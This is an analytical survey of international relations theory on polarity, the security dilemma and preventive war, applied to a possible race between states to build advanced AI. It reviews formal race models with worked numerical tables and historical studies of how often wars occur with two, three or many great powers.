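William Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) argues that great powers often fight over who leads, and are most likely to do so when each thinks it might win. If there is only one great power and everyone can see its lead, no second state can hope to take over, and the others have little to gain from an alliance that would still be too weak. The leader can also calm quarrels among the other states before they turn into arms races.

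Wohlforth thought that geography protected the American lead in particular. Oceans separate the United States from the other strong states, each of which has strong neighbours. A state that armed itself to challenge the Americans would alarm its neighbours first, and they would start balancing against it.

Nuno Monteiro argues that a single leading power will still fight weaker states. During the Cold War, a small state that quarreled with one superpower could turn to the other for protection, and its protector had reasons to restrain it. With only one superpower, the small state must either give in or arm itself as best it can, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and the superpower may attack before it succeeds. If the superpower instead withdraws from a region, the states there have to protect themselves and may fight one another.

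Wohlforth and Monteiro can both be right, since Wohlforth writes mainly about wars between great powers and Monteiro about wars that involve lesser powers. But both assume a leader that is already far ahead. The period when a state is still pulling ahead may be much more dangerous.

### The security dilemma

Rivalry can arise even between states that want nothing from each other. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the dilemma as the problem that many of the ways a state can make itself safer make others less safe. Before 1914, for example, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies.

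Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, Britain would gain. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off, and if both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money without changing its position. The memorandum therefore recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would build.

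A promise to leave the border alone would have helped only a little, because governments cannot bind their successors. Jervis thinks the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether a state can tell a rival's preparations for defence from preparations for attack.

Whether rival powers check or provoke one another depends partly on how much defence costs relative to attack. Suppose it takes 50 cents of defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack. If one side adds $100 million to its forces, the other can answer with $50 million, the first with $25 million, and so on, and the total never passes $200 million. If it takes $1.50 instead, each answer is larger than the last and the race has no natural end. The advantage of striking first also matters. If it is large, a government that merely fears war has a reason to attack before its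 rival does.

Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage matter as much as the weapons themselves. Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded most European leaders before 1914 that the attacker would win, so they spent heavily on arms, signed up allies in advance and hurried to mobilise. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, and in Jervis's view both sides would have stayed behind their own defences if they had known this.

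Telling offensive weapons from defensive ones is harder. Forts seem to threaten nobody because they cannot move, but Hitler built them too, and his foreign minister said in 1936 that they would make other countries reconsider relying on France. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Jervis still thinks the distinction is clear enough to be useful in many cases. In those cases, peaceful states can recognise one another and get a warning if one of them becomes aggressive.

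Two questions with two answers each give four possible worlds:

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations for attack and defence look alike** | Peaceful states arm like aggressors, and a crisis rewards whoever strikes first. Europe before 1914 came close to this. | States alarm one another somewhat, but all of them can be fairly safe at once. Jervis thinks most of history looked like this. |
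| **They look different** | States can arm without alarming others, but conquest is possible. An aggressor's build-up gives warning. | States can protect themselves without alarming anyone, and attack rarely pays. |

The scheme works best for states that would be content with what they have. If a rival wants more, trying to reassure it may only encourage it. Jervis himself did not see the security dilemma everywhere. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls being stunned to find Jervis arguing that the dilemma had not caused the Cold War.

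### Why a fast shift in power can cause a war

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is nearly always a deal both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains why rational governments may still fail to reach one.

Secrets may keep rival powers from reaching a compromise. On the eve of the Russo-Japanese War in 1904, Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Russian leaders were almost certain that Japan would lose, and they refused to compromise. Japan could not convince them otherwise, because they would not have believed a boast, and proof would have revealed the plans on which Japan's chances depended.

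Governments can also fail to reach a peaceful settlement when neither side has secrets. Suppose both know that one of them is about to become much stronger. The rising state can promise to remain moderate, but nobody can hold it to the promise, and once it is strong it will gain by breaking it. The declining state may then prefer to fight while it still can, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack later, because, according to Fearon, it fears the peace terms it will have to accept.

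In an example with invented numbers, two states divide a prize worth 1 every year. The declining state has an even chance of winning a war now, but only a 10 percent chance from next year on. The winner keeps the whole prize for good, and the war does damage to the declining state equal to 20 percent of the prize in every year that follows.

1. If it fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 a year for ever.
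2. If it waits, a war next year would be worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 a year, which is worse than surrender. The rising state can therefore demand everything, and the declining state will get nothing from then on.
3. The best peace that the rising state can credibly offer is the whole prize this year, worth 1, and nothing afterwards.

The choice depends on how much the declining state cares about the future. Let δ be the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps for each year of delay. The war is then worth 0.3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 1, the value of peace, when δ is above 0.7. With a δ of 0.9, the state would value the war at 3 and would attack even if its rival were offering everything it could.

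The threshold for the discount factor, δ, depends on how a model counts the costs of war. Fearon counts them once, at the start. In his model the declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and c is the declining state's cost of war. With chances of 0.5 and 0.9 and a cost of 0.2, the threshold drops to about 0.59.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes that war destroys a fixed share of the prize. He also lets the declining state make the offers, so it keeps something even after the shift. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the same chances give a patience threshold of about 0.83. None of these levels of patience is unusual for a government that expects to stay in office.

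Powell's more general result is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in a single period than the two sides would save by not fighting. If war destroys a fifth of the prize and both states are very patient, a single shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause a war. A fall from 50 to 10 percent in one year is a shift of 40 points, well over that threshold.

A slower decline gives the rising state more time to make concessions that keep its rival from fighting. With a δ of 0.9 and the same destruction, the declining state would value a war now at 4. If its chances of winning fell all at once, the best peace would be worth only about 3.5, so it would fight. If they fell by 10 points a year for four years, the rising state could let it have the whole prize for the first four years, and peace would be worth about 5.3. Only a state with a δ above about 0.96 would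 still fight.

A large first-strike advantage can destroy a bargain in a similar way. Fearon shows that no peace will hold if attacking first, rather than being attacked first, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. He doubts that this has often caused a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer.

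The preventive-war model weakens Waltz's case for two powers. He argued that clear dangers keep rivals cautious, but in this model both sides see everything clearly and still fight. Powell makes a related point about the 1930s, when the British became less willing to satisfy Hitler as they learned more about what he wanted.

Fear of decline has influenced governments. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 had begun as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, but at first they hoped Russia would back down over Serbia, so the fear probably made them more willing to take a risk that they also had other reasons to take.

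Fearon also mentions a remedy in which a rising state gives away some of its new strength. European states sometimes did this when they gained territory and let their rivals make matching gains. The remedy works only if the state can hand over whatever is making it strong.

### When balancing comes too late

Balancing takes time because rivals have to notice a threat, agree on what it means, and then build something or find allies. Jervis argues that peaceful states get warning of a threat because offensive weapons almost always take a long time to build and are hard to disguise. A transformative technology might be quick to build, easy to hide, or both.

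If a lead takes two years to become decisive, and rivals need six months to notice it and a year to respond, they act in time with six months to spare. If the lead becomes decisive in nine months, they are too late even if they notice it on the first day. More rivals would help only if they could respond faster together, since ten states that each need a year would also be too late.

An intelligence explosion could produce a lead of this kind. It would also be the sort of abrupt shift in power that leads to war in Powell's model, if rivals saw it coming. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's work to this case and argues that secrets and especially unenforceable promises create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. A slower explosion would reduce the danger, because small concessions might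 be enough to keep the peace.

A hidden lead defeats balancing even if it grows slowly. Shipyards are hard to conceal, but a better algorithm may leave few traces outside the lab that developed it. If rivals notice a two-year lead only after eighteen months and need another year to respond, they are six months late. Waltz would expect two powers to be better at detecting such a lead because they watch each other closely. Several powers would have more spies between them, but each might leave both the spying and the fighting to the others.

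Secrecy can also lower or raise the risk of war. Rivals have no reason to attack a state whose lead they do not suspect, so the world may stay at peace until resistance is useless. They are more likely to attack when they suspect a lead but cannot measure it. A state without a lead may be unable to prove that it has none, just as Japan could not prove its strength in 1904, and rivals might attack it for an advantage it does not have. A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI projects has the same problem of knowing when to act. Inspections would help, but a state may refuse them for fear that the inspectors will learn how to catch up.

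## Formal models of technology races

A state that fears falling behind a rival can attack it or speed up its own work, but rushing a dangerous technology is itself risky. During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the American government to wait for more calculations and tests. The team showed that ignition was very unlikely, but Teller and some colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes the government's haste partly to its ignorance of Germany's progress.

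Researchers have built mathematical models of technology races to work out how much caution rivals give up and whether the number of rivals matters. The models deal almost entirely with technical safety, because the danger in them is an accident rather than a war.

### Capability minus safety

Much of this work starts from a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, designed for a race to build the first powerful AI. It has four rules:

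1. There are n teams. Chance gives each one a capability, x, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest capability minus safety, x − s, builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whichever team caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward rivals. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

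The number µ measures how much ability counts compared with recklessness. If µ is 1, the least able team possible can match the most able and most careful team by dropping all its precautions. If µ is 5, dropping them closes only a fifth of the gap.

The paper then looks for a Nash equilibrium in each of three cases, which differ in what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

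### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this resembled AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams face the same choice, so they all pick the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

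- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, because capabilities are spread over a range of width µ and a small push takes it past the best rival with about that probability.
- Winning in place of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/µ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

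In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/µ = 1/n and s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, the formula gives s ≥ 1, where 1 is total safety, so every team takes full precautions.

The risk of disaster is 1 − s. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety of one half, for a risk of 50 percent, and five teams choose one fifth, for a risk of 80 percent. Risk rises with the number of teams because a team's own carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, and with five teams its chance of winning is only one in five. The gain from a small cut in safety is the same however many teams there are.

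### When each team knows its own strength

Now let each team know its own capability but nobody else's. A strong team will probably win whatever it does, so it has more to lose by being careless, and safety rises with capability. The chance that a team of capability x beats all the others is (x/µ) to the power n − 1. Balancing gain against loss as before gives the condition se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. A straight line satisfies it:

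s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises to 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five when each team knows its own capability. The race is more dangerous because the most capable team possible chooses the same level of safety that every team chose without that knowledge, and every weaker team chooses less.

### Why five rivals can be safer than two

Adding rivals can also reduce the danger, unlike in the cases so far. If ability counts for more (µ = 5), teams dislike each other less (e = 0.5), and each team knows only its own capability, the risk of disaster is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

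A team now cuts corners only if its capability is below en − e + 1, or 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. Extra competition still does harm by raising this threshold, so that more capable teams also take risks. However, the strongest team wins, so there is danger only if every team is below the threshold. The chance of that is 0.3 squared, or 9 percent, with two teams, and 0.6 to the fifth power, or 7.8 percent, with five. In those cases, the winner also tends to be closer to the threshold when there are five teams. Its AI then fails one time in six on average, compared with one in three when there are two teams. The overall chance of failure is therefore 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

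This result is fragile. Five teams are safer than two only if µ is above about 3.8 when e = 0.5, or above about 7.3 at full enmity. The result also depends on secrecy, as the next case shows.

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the top two matter. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it an expected payoff of s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore better for the runner-up when s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at that level. The leader can take full precautions when its lead is large, but hardly any when it is narrow. Adding teams narrows the lead on average, because the expected gap between the top two is µ/(n + 1).

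The table gives the risk of disaster for several settings, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| µ | Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
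| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 21.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0% | 16.7% | 38.5% |

Five teams are safer than two in only one of these comparisons. Lower enmity and a larger µ greatly reduce the risk in nearly every case, so both seem to matter more than the number of teams.

Another model reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of teams. In *To regulate or not* (2019), some teams always follow safety rules, some never do, and some do as long as the others do. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one team that never follows them, and that team gains so much speed that it wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the weak teams cut corners, and they usually lose to a stronger one. Adding rivals is therefore a bad idea if recklessness is mostly a matter of temperament.

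### Whether rivals should know each other's progress

In the settings with µ = 5, openness does a lot of harm, which would weaken the case for using inspections to calm a race. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead, and research is rarely that predictable.

Emery-Xu and colleagues relax that assumption. Their players are two states, with the same payoffs as before: 1 for a safe win, 1 − η for a rival's safe win (η is their symbol for enmity) and 0 for a disaster. A state with a score of k₁ now beats a rival with a score of k₂ with probability

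exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The number m measures the decisiveness of the race. A competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and 99 percent if m is 50. The older model is the limit as m goes to infinity.

A more decisive race is generally more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes the race safer. When states can see each other's progress, a state that is far behind gives up and the leader can take its time, but states that are nearly level drop their precautions. In the case the paper plots (µ = 1.44, η = 0.9), openness is safer than secrecy as long as m is below 6.

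Even above that threshold, openness can add little risk. With the same settings and an infinite m, the older formulas give a risk of about 49.5 percent with or without openness. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, by contrast, openness tripled the risk for two teams.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where both states run dangerous tests, so that the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. Each state then gains less from its own care, because part of the danger depends on what the other does, and the race becomes more dangerous whatever the two sides know.

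Some real races fit the model. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the Americans would think they had lost the race. The US Air Force did think it was far behind, but the United States sped up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the case of private information, in which a state that believes itself weak takes more risks. The history of the atomic bomb fits the claim about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. As the estimates narrowed, governments spent heavily and became less patient about safety.

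These stories make the mechanism easier to picture, but they are weak evidence for it. Each combination of gap and secrecy is illustrated by one race, chosen from many in history. In addition, the danger in the missile race came mainly from the size of the arsenals, which the model leaves out.

Hostility can matter as much as information. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of when states deploy risky technologies, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable does not deploy unless it catches up with the leader.

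### A disaster that deters nobody

In all the models so far, a team that cuts safety makes a disaster more likely, and fear of that disaster restrains it at least a little. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) removes this restraint.

His players are two states that can each deploy AGI at any moment. The AI is worth V and costs I to deploy. It turns out safe with probability π, which rises the longer the two sides wait, because both are learning. If it is not safe, each state loses D. The state that deploys is the leader, and the other, the follower, gets a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. Their expected payoffs are:

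- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better when V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that does not depend on D.

Suppose, for illustration, that π is 0.8, I is 10, D is 100 and S is zero. A state prefers leading to following once V passes 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only once V passes 37.5. If V is 30, the leader can expect −6 and the follower −20, so each state would rather deploy at an expected loss than let the other lead. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. If D rises to 1,000, the upper threshold rises to 262.5 while the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring either state.

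Matters get worse if a state thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it gives its own AI an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent, and D is again 100, it would do no worse by deploying an AI with no value than by following.

Tan's result depends on comparing only two options for each state, deploying now or letting its rival deploy now, with the same chance of disaster. The comparison omits the case in which both wait. In the example, waiting has no penalty and may lead to a safer AI, which is plainly better than −6. A state that expected its rival to wait would wait too. Tan acknowledges that he treats the rival's acceleration as the default in a race already under way, not as a choice that anyone could influence. His model therefore describes states that have stopped hoping for restraint from each other, but it does not show that they were right to stop.

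The same assumption lies behind his claim that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would not slow the race. Such an accident would raise everyone's estimate of D, but D has already cancelled out. If states could still respond to each other's restraint, a higher D might lead them to slow down.

In the model, sharing the prize works better than fear. Giving the follower 40 percent of it would raise the example's deployment limit from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which the two states together would gain from deploying. Tan also proposes that a state post a deposit and forfeit it if it deploys without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice the cost of global ruin. He concedes that nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still help.

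He is also cautious about openness. Reliable monitoring calms both sides while neither is close to deployment. Near the end of the race, it may prompt the laggard to sprint by revealing that its rival is about to win.

### When stopping serves a state's own interest

If states can choose restraint, it matters whether each would stop racing if it could count on the other to stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced than that both did. In a trust game, each prefers to stop as long as the other stops. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue informally that the race to superintelligence is a trust game.

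*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the think tank RAND, models two countries that choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace of development and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The model assumes that exactly one of them will get AGI. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived downside of hurrying, they tend to hurry. If the downside is greater, they may still hurry, but an agreement not to becomes more stable. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also finds that adding shared risks that accumulate could create conditions for cooperation.

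*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be for two states to prefer pausing to racing towards superintelligence. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. Pausing carries no such risk but is slower. A state values its own safe win at 1 and its rival's at 1 − W, while a catastrophe is a loss of C for both. As in the work of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the winner depends partly on luck.

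Suppose two equally capable states are in a race where the winner takes everything (W = 1) and luck plays a small part. If one races while the other pauses, the racing state wins 82 percent of the time. The table shows one state's expected payoff for three values of C, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What the states do | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
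| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing beats pausing whether the rival pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06), so both race and get 0.28 each, when both pausing would have given them 0.50. When C is 3, a state would pause if it trusted its rival to pause, and race if it did not. When C is 10, it would pause even if its rival raced. The shifts between these three patterns occur when C is about 1.6 and 8.9. If luck plays a larger part, they occur at much lower values, about 0.8 and 2.2 in another case the paper plots, because a state then gains less by racing.

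Unequal states may behave differently. Suppose that one state leads by slightly more than a sprint could make up, and that C is 3. The leader will then pause whatever its rival does, because it expects to win anyway. The laggard will race, because that is its only real chance of winning. The paper calls this world "Subversion". It weakens the hope that a clear leader could ease the competition by slowing down first.

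The high cost of catastrophe in Roussel and colleagues' model, which they present as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues, is mostly a change of scale. Rational choices depend only on the relative sizes of the gaps between payoffs, so a catastrophe cost of C with a winner's advantage of W is equivalent to an enmity of W/(1 + C). Catastrophe costs of 1.6 and 8.9 therefore correspond to enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10. In both models, states become careful when losing to a rival seems minor compared with a disaster. The newer model produces a trust game because it gives states only two options, a full race or a full pause, so a state's best move can change when its rival's move changes.

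In the payoff calculation, two states that pause still finish the race, but with perfect safety, and one of them takes the whole prize. The payoff of 0.50 is an even chance of winning everything or nothing. A real moratorium would leave both states roughly where they were, which a cautious government might prefer but a confident leader might not.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. This doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason for care with the paper's further claim that the perceived harm of a catastrophe is rising, so a moratorium may be closer than people think. As evidence, the paper cites open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and new government institutes. These show that worry has spread, but not that any government considers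 the harm of a catastrophe 1.6 times as large as the prize, let alone 8.9 times.

### What the models take for granted

In all of these models, the modellers assume that somebody will win, that winning is worth a known amount, and that the race then ends. If the lead turns out to be small or temporary, W and e are small too, and most of the danger disappears from the calculations. A government cannot learn from the models whether the lead will be small or temporary. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, disputes that the payoffs have the form advocates of racing assume.

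The trade-off between speed and safety is another assumption. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each added unit of safety always reduces performance by one unit. Some precautions do slow a project down, but an AI system that ignores its instructions is a poor weapon and product, so some safety work might help a team win. The models also assume that enough caution removes all or nearly all of the danger. If nobody knows how to make the technology safe, a slow and careful team could cause the same disaster a little later.

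In these models, a team with no rivals takes every precaution and runs no risk. This assumption favours a single project in any comparison between one power and several. The models leave out ordinary reasons a monopolist might be careless, such as overconfidence, secrecy, or a leader who wants results before an anniversary.

In the original model, a disaster also hurts all competitors equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. This may be right for a runaway superintelligence, but it probably isn't for a leak from a weapons laboratory. A state that expected to bear most of the damage would have a much stronger reason to be careful, and Tan's cancellation would fail.

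The losing side cannot attack in any of these models either, so they leave out preventive war, the danger that worried Fearon and Powell. A wide gap between two rivals often looks safe in these models because the leader can relax and the laggard may give up. But a state that fears what the leader will do next might see the same gap as a reason to strike.

Each player in these models is also a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide the choices of their firms. Roussel and colleagues admit that real policy results from many smaller contests, such as those between American parties that face an election every four years. A government could want a pause but fail to impose it on its own companies. Since n is the number of separate competitors, five rival laboratories inside one dominant state still make a five-team race.

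## What the record of war says about the number of great powers

The race models leave out war, and the theories of polarity contradict one another, so some researchers have turned to the historical record to see how the amount of war has varied with the number of great powers. They first have to decide which states were great powers, which conflicts count as wars and how to measure a war's size. Their results depend on these decisions nearly as much as on the history itself.

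### Fewer wars or smaller ones

In *International Subsystems*, an early study, Michael Haas divided the history of Europe, Asia and Hawaii into regional state systems, judged how many poles each had, and compared his judgements with two existing lists of wars. He concluded that "bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars". But the systems with more great powers were also larger, and in his analysis both features were associated with more wars. The extra wars may be due as much to size as to the number of great powers.

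Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War* (1984), came close to the opposite conclusion. He used the Correlates of War data, a large academic collection on states, alliances and wars since 1815. At roughly five-year intervals up to 1965, he recorded how combined capabilities were distributed among the four to eight great powers, then added up the wars of the next five years. He measured the size of a war in nation-months, so a war that four countries fight for ten months counts as 40.

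Wayman called a period bipolar in power if the two strongest states held more than half of the great powers' capabilities. Power was spread more evenly than that 34 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the wars involving great powers began in those periods, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The wars differed much more in size. Three-quarters of those that began when power was more evenly spread were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those that began when it was concentrated were small.

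This supports Waltz, who thought two powers safer than several, less than it seems to. About two-thirds of Wayman's 31 readings count as bipolar, but only the last few of the 31 come from the Cold War. Most of his bipolar years therefore fall before 1945, when by most scholars' count there were five or more great powers. He found, in effect, that wars stayed smaller when two members of a larger group were well ahead of the rest. The finding also depends heavily on two events, since power was most evenly spread around 1900 and just before the Second World War.

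### Alliance camps

Several equal powers can still divide into two hostile camps, as they did before 1914. Wayman therefore measured alliances separately. He treated great powers that all had defence pacts with one another as a single pole, and divided the number of poles by the number of great powers. If three of five great powers are all allied with one another and the other two are unallied, there are three poles and the ratio is 0.6.

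Alliance patterns and the two leaders' share of power were almost unrelated. Their correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one. Calling an era "bipolar" without saying which kind can therefore be quite misleading.

In the twentieth century, more war followed when alliances tightened. The correlation between changes in the looseness of alliances and changes in the amount of war was −0.56, which accounts for about 31 percent of the variation. In the nineteenth century, by contrast, more war followed when alliances loosened. Wayman suggests that governments of that period left their alliances when they saw a war coming, to keep their options open, so the loosening was a symptom of hostility. He had no measure of hostility to test this. The expectation of war could also explain his twentieth-century result, because governments that expect a war may rush to sign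 pacts.

Wayman theorized that rigid camps make war more likely. But he measured war in nation-months, so his test shows that more fighting followed, but not that there were more wars.

He thought Waltz could be right about power, and Deutsch and Singer about alliances. The safest arrangement for the nuclear age would then be two dominant powers, with many alliances that cut across the divide between them. He concluded that governments should welcome political variety among their allies and avoid spreading weapons technologies that might upset the position of the two dominant powers.

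Another political scientist, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, studied the same century and found more war after the number of alliance clusters grew. He counted the clusters among all states, large and small, and then the pairs those clusters could form. In 1960 one of his eleven clusters consisted of Finland and Mongolia. That cluster raised the number of possible pairs from 45 to 55, as much as NATO did. By his measure the 1950s were among the four decades with the most scattered alliances, but by Wayman's they were the decade with the tightest blocs since Napoleon. Wayman compared eight published measures of alliance patterns and found that some moved in opposite directions.

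### Three powers

Systems of exactly three great powers are rare, and modern history has no undisputed example. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, looked for them in the ancient world and found three that lasted long enough to study. The first consisted of Egypt, Macedon and the Seleucid Empire, which fought over the remains of Alexander the Great's conquests from 281 to 202 BC. The other two were China's Three Kingdoms of the third century AD and the three states that divided the country between 535 and 577.

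He counted nine central wars in 174 years. A central war is a high-intensity war that involves most of the great powers and could threaten the survival of at least one. He compared that rate with earlier counts for systems of two powers and of many, and in a footnote he gave different figures from a larger dataset of his own.

| Great powers | Main evidence | Average years between central wars | The same in the larger dataset |
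|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Six systems, 1,015 years in all | 35 | 31 |
| Three | Three systems, 174 years in all | 19 | – |
| Four or more | Europe, 1556–1945 | 39 | 85 |

Motin concludes that three is the most dangerous number of great powers. Any two can crush the third, which would have nobody else to turn to. The second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars. It had the most to gain from bringing down the leader, and it could expect the weakest power not to help the leader bring it down.

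The two weaker powers usually worked together, at least for a time. In China the kingdom of Wei had about 35 million people, more than twice as many as Wu and Shu combined. Wu and Shu fought each other early on, then stayed allied against Wei for about four decades. In 263 Wei attacked Shu, which had exhausted itself in constant campaigns. Wu tried to draw off the attackers, failed, and then hurried to seize eastern Shu before Wei could. Shu surrendered the next year, and Wu was destroyed in 280.

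The same scramble followed whenever one of the three powers began to collapse. When rebellion and a disputed succession crippled Egypt, Macedon and the Seleucids secretly agreed to divide it between them. Egypt and several Greek cities then asked Rome for help, and Rome's intervention ended the system.

Nine wars are a small sample from which to infer a law. If central wars came at random at the rate for two powers, 174 years would produce about five of them on average, and the chance of nine or more would be roughly 7 percent. At the rate of one every 31 years, that chance rises to about 12 percent. Motin also concedes that the Three Kingdoms period could count as one continuous war, which would cut his total from nine to seven, or one every 25 years.

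His definition also favours systems with more powers, because a war counts as central only if it involves most of them. A serious war between two powers therefore counts in a system of three but not in a system of six, which is why the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 is missing from the European list. Some of the difference between three powers and many is a result of this definition.

Motin chose cases that differed in geography, culture and weapons, so that the number of powers would be the obvious thing they had in common. But in all three cases, the states were also competing to rule an empire that had broken up. Alexander's successors wanted to restore his realm, and the Chinese rulers wanted to reunite China. Powers that each want to rule everything would probably fight often however many there were.

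### One leading power

The main count of years at war in a world with one great power comes from Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured*. By his figures, the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War, or 59 percent of the time. In earlier periods, great powers spent 18 percent of their years at war when there were several of them and 16 percent when there were two.

These percentages measure the share of time each power spent at war, not the total amount of war in the system. Six great powers that each fight 18 percent of the time together spend a little over one power-year at war every year, while a single power that fights 59 percent of the time spends about 0.6. Long campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq account for most of the 13 years, and both were far less deadly than a world war.

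The count still shows that a single leader need not be peaceful. Monteiro argues in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that the United States can keep its military lead only by staying engaged around the world and accommodating China's economic growth, and that this strategy will lead it to fight often. But the evidence comes from one country over two decades, and a different government in Washington might have fought fewer wars. Nobody knows how a leader with different institutions or a far larger lead would behave.

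### How often rivals stop a leader

Most of the evidence that states balance against a would-be conqueror comes from modern Europe. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, brought together eight studies of other places and periods:

- Assyria and its neighbours, 900–600 BC
- the Greek city-states and Persia in the fifth century BC
- the Greek world around 200 BC, when Rome moved in
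- ancient India, about 600–232 BC
- ancient China up to its unification
- the expansion of Rome
- the Americas, AD 1400–1800
- East Asia, AD 1300–1900

They counted a state as balancing only if it was trying to check the power that might dominate the whole system. Joining that power to defeat a local enemy counted as the opposite. They also looked at whether states built up their own strength or copied the leader's methods, so that they could credit the theory with partial success even where one state won in the end.

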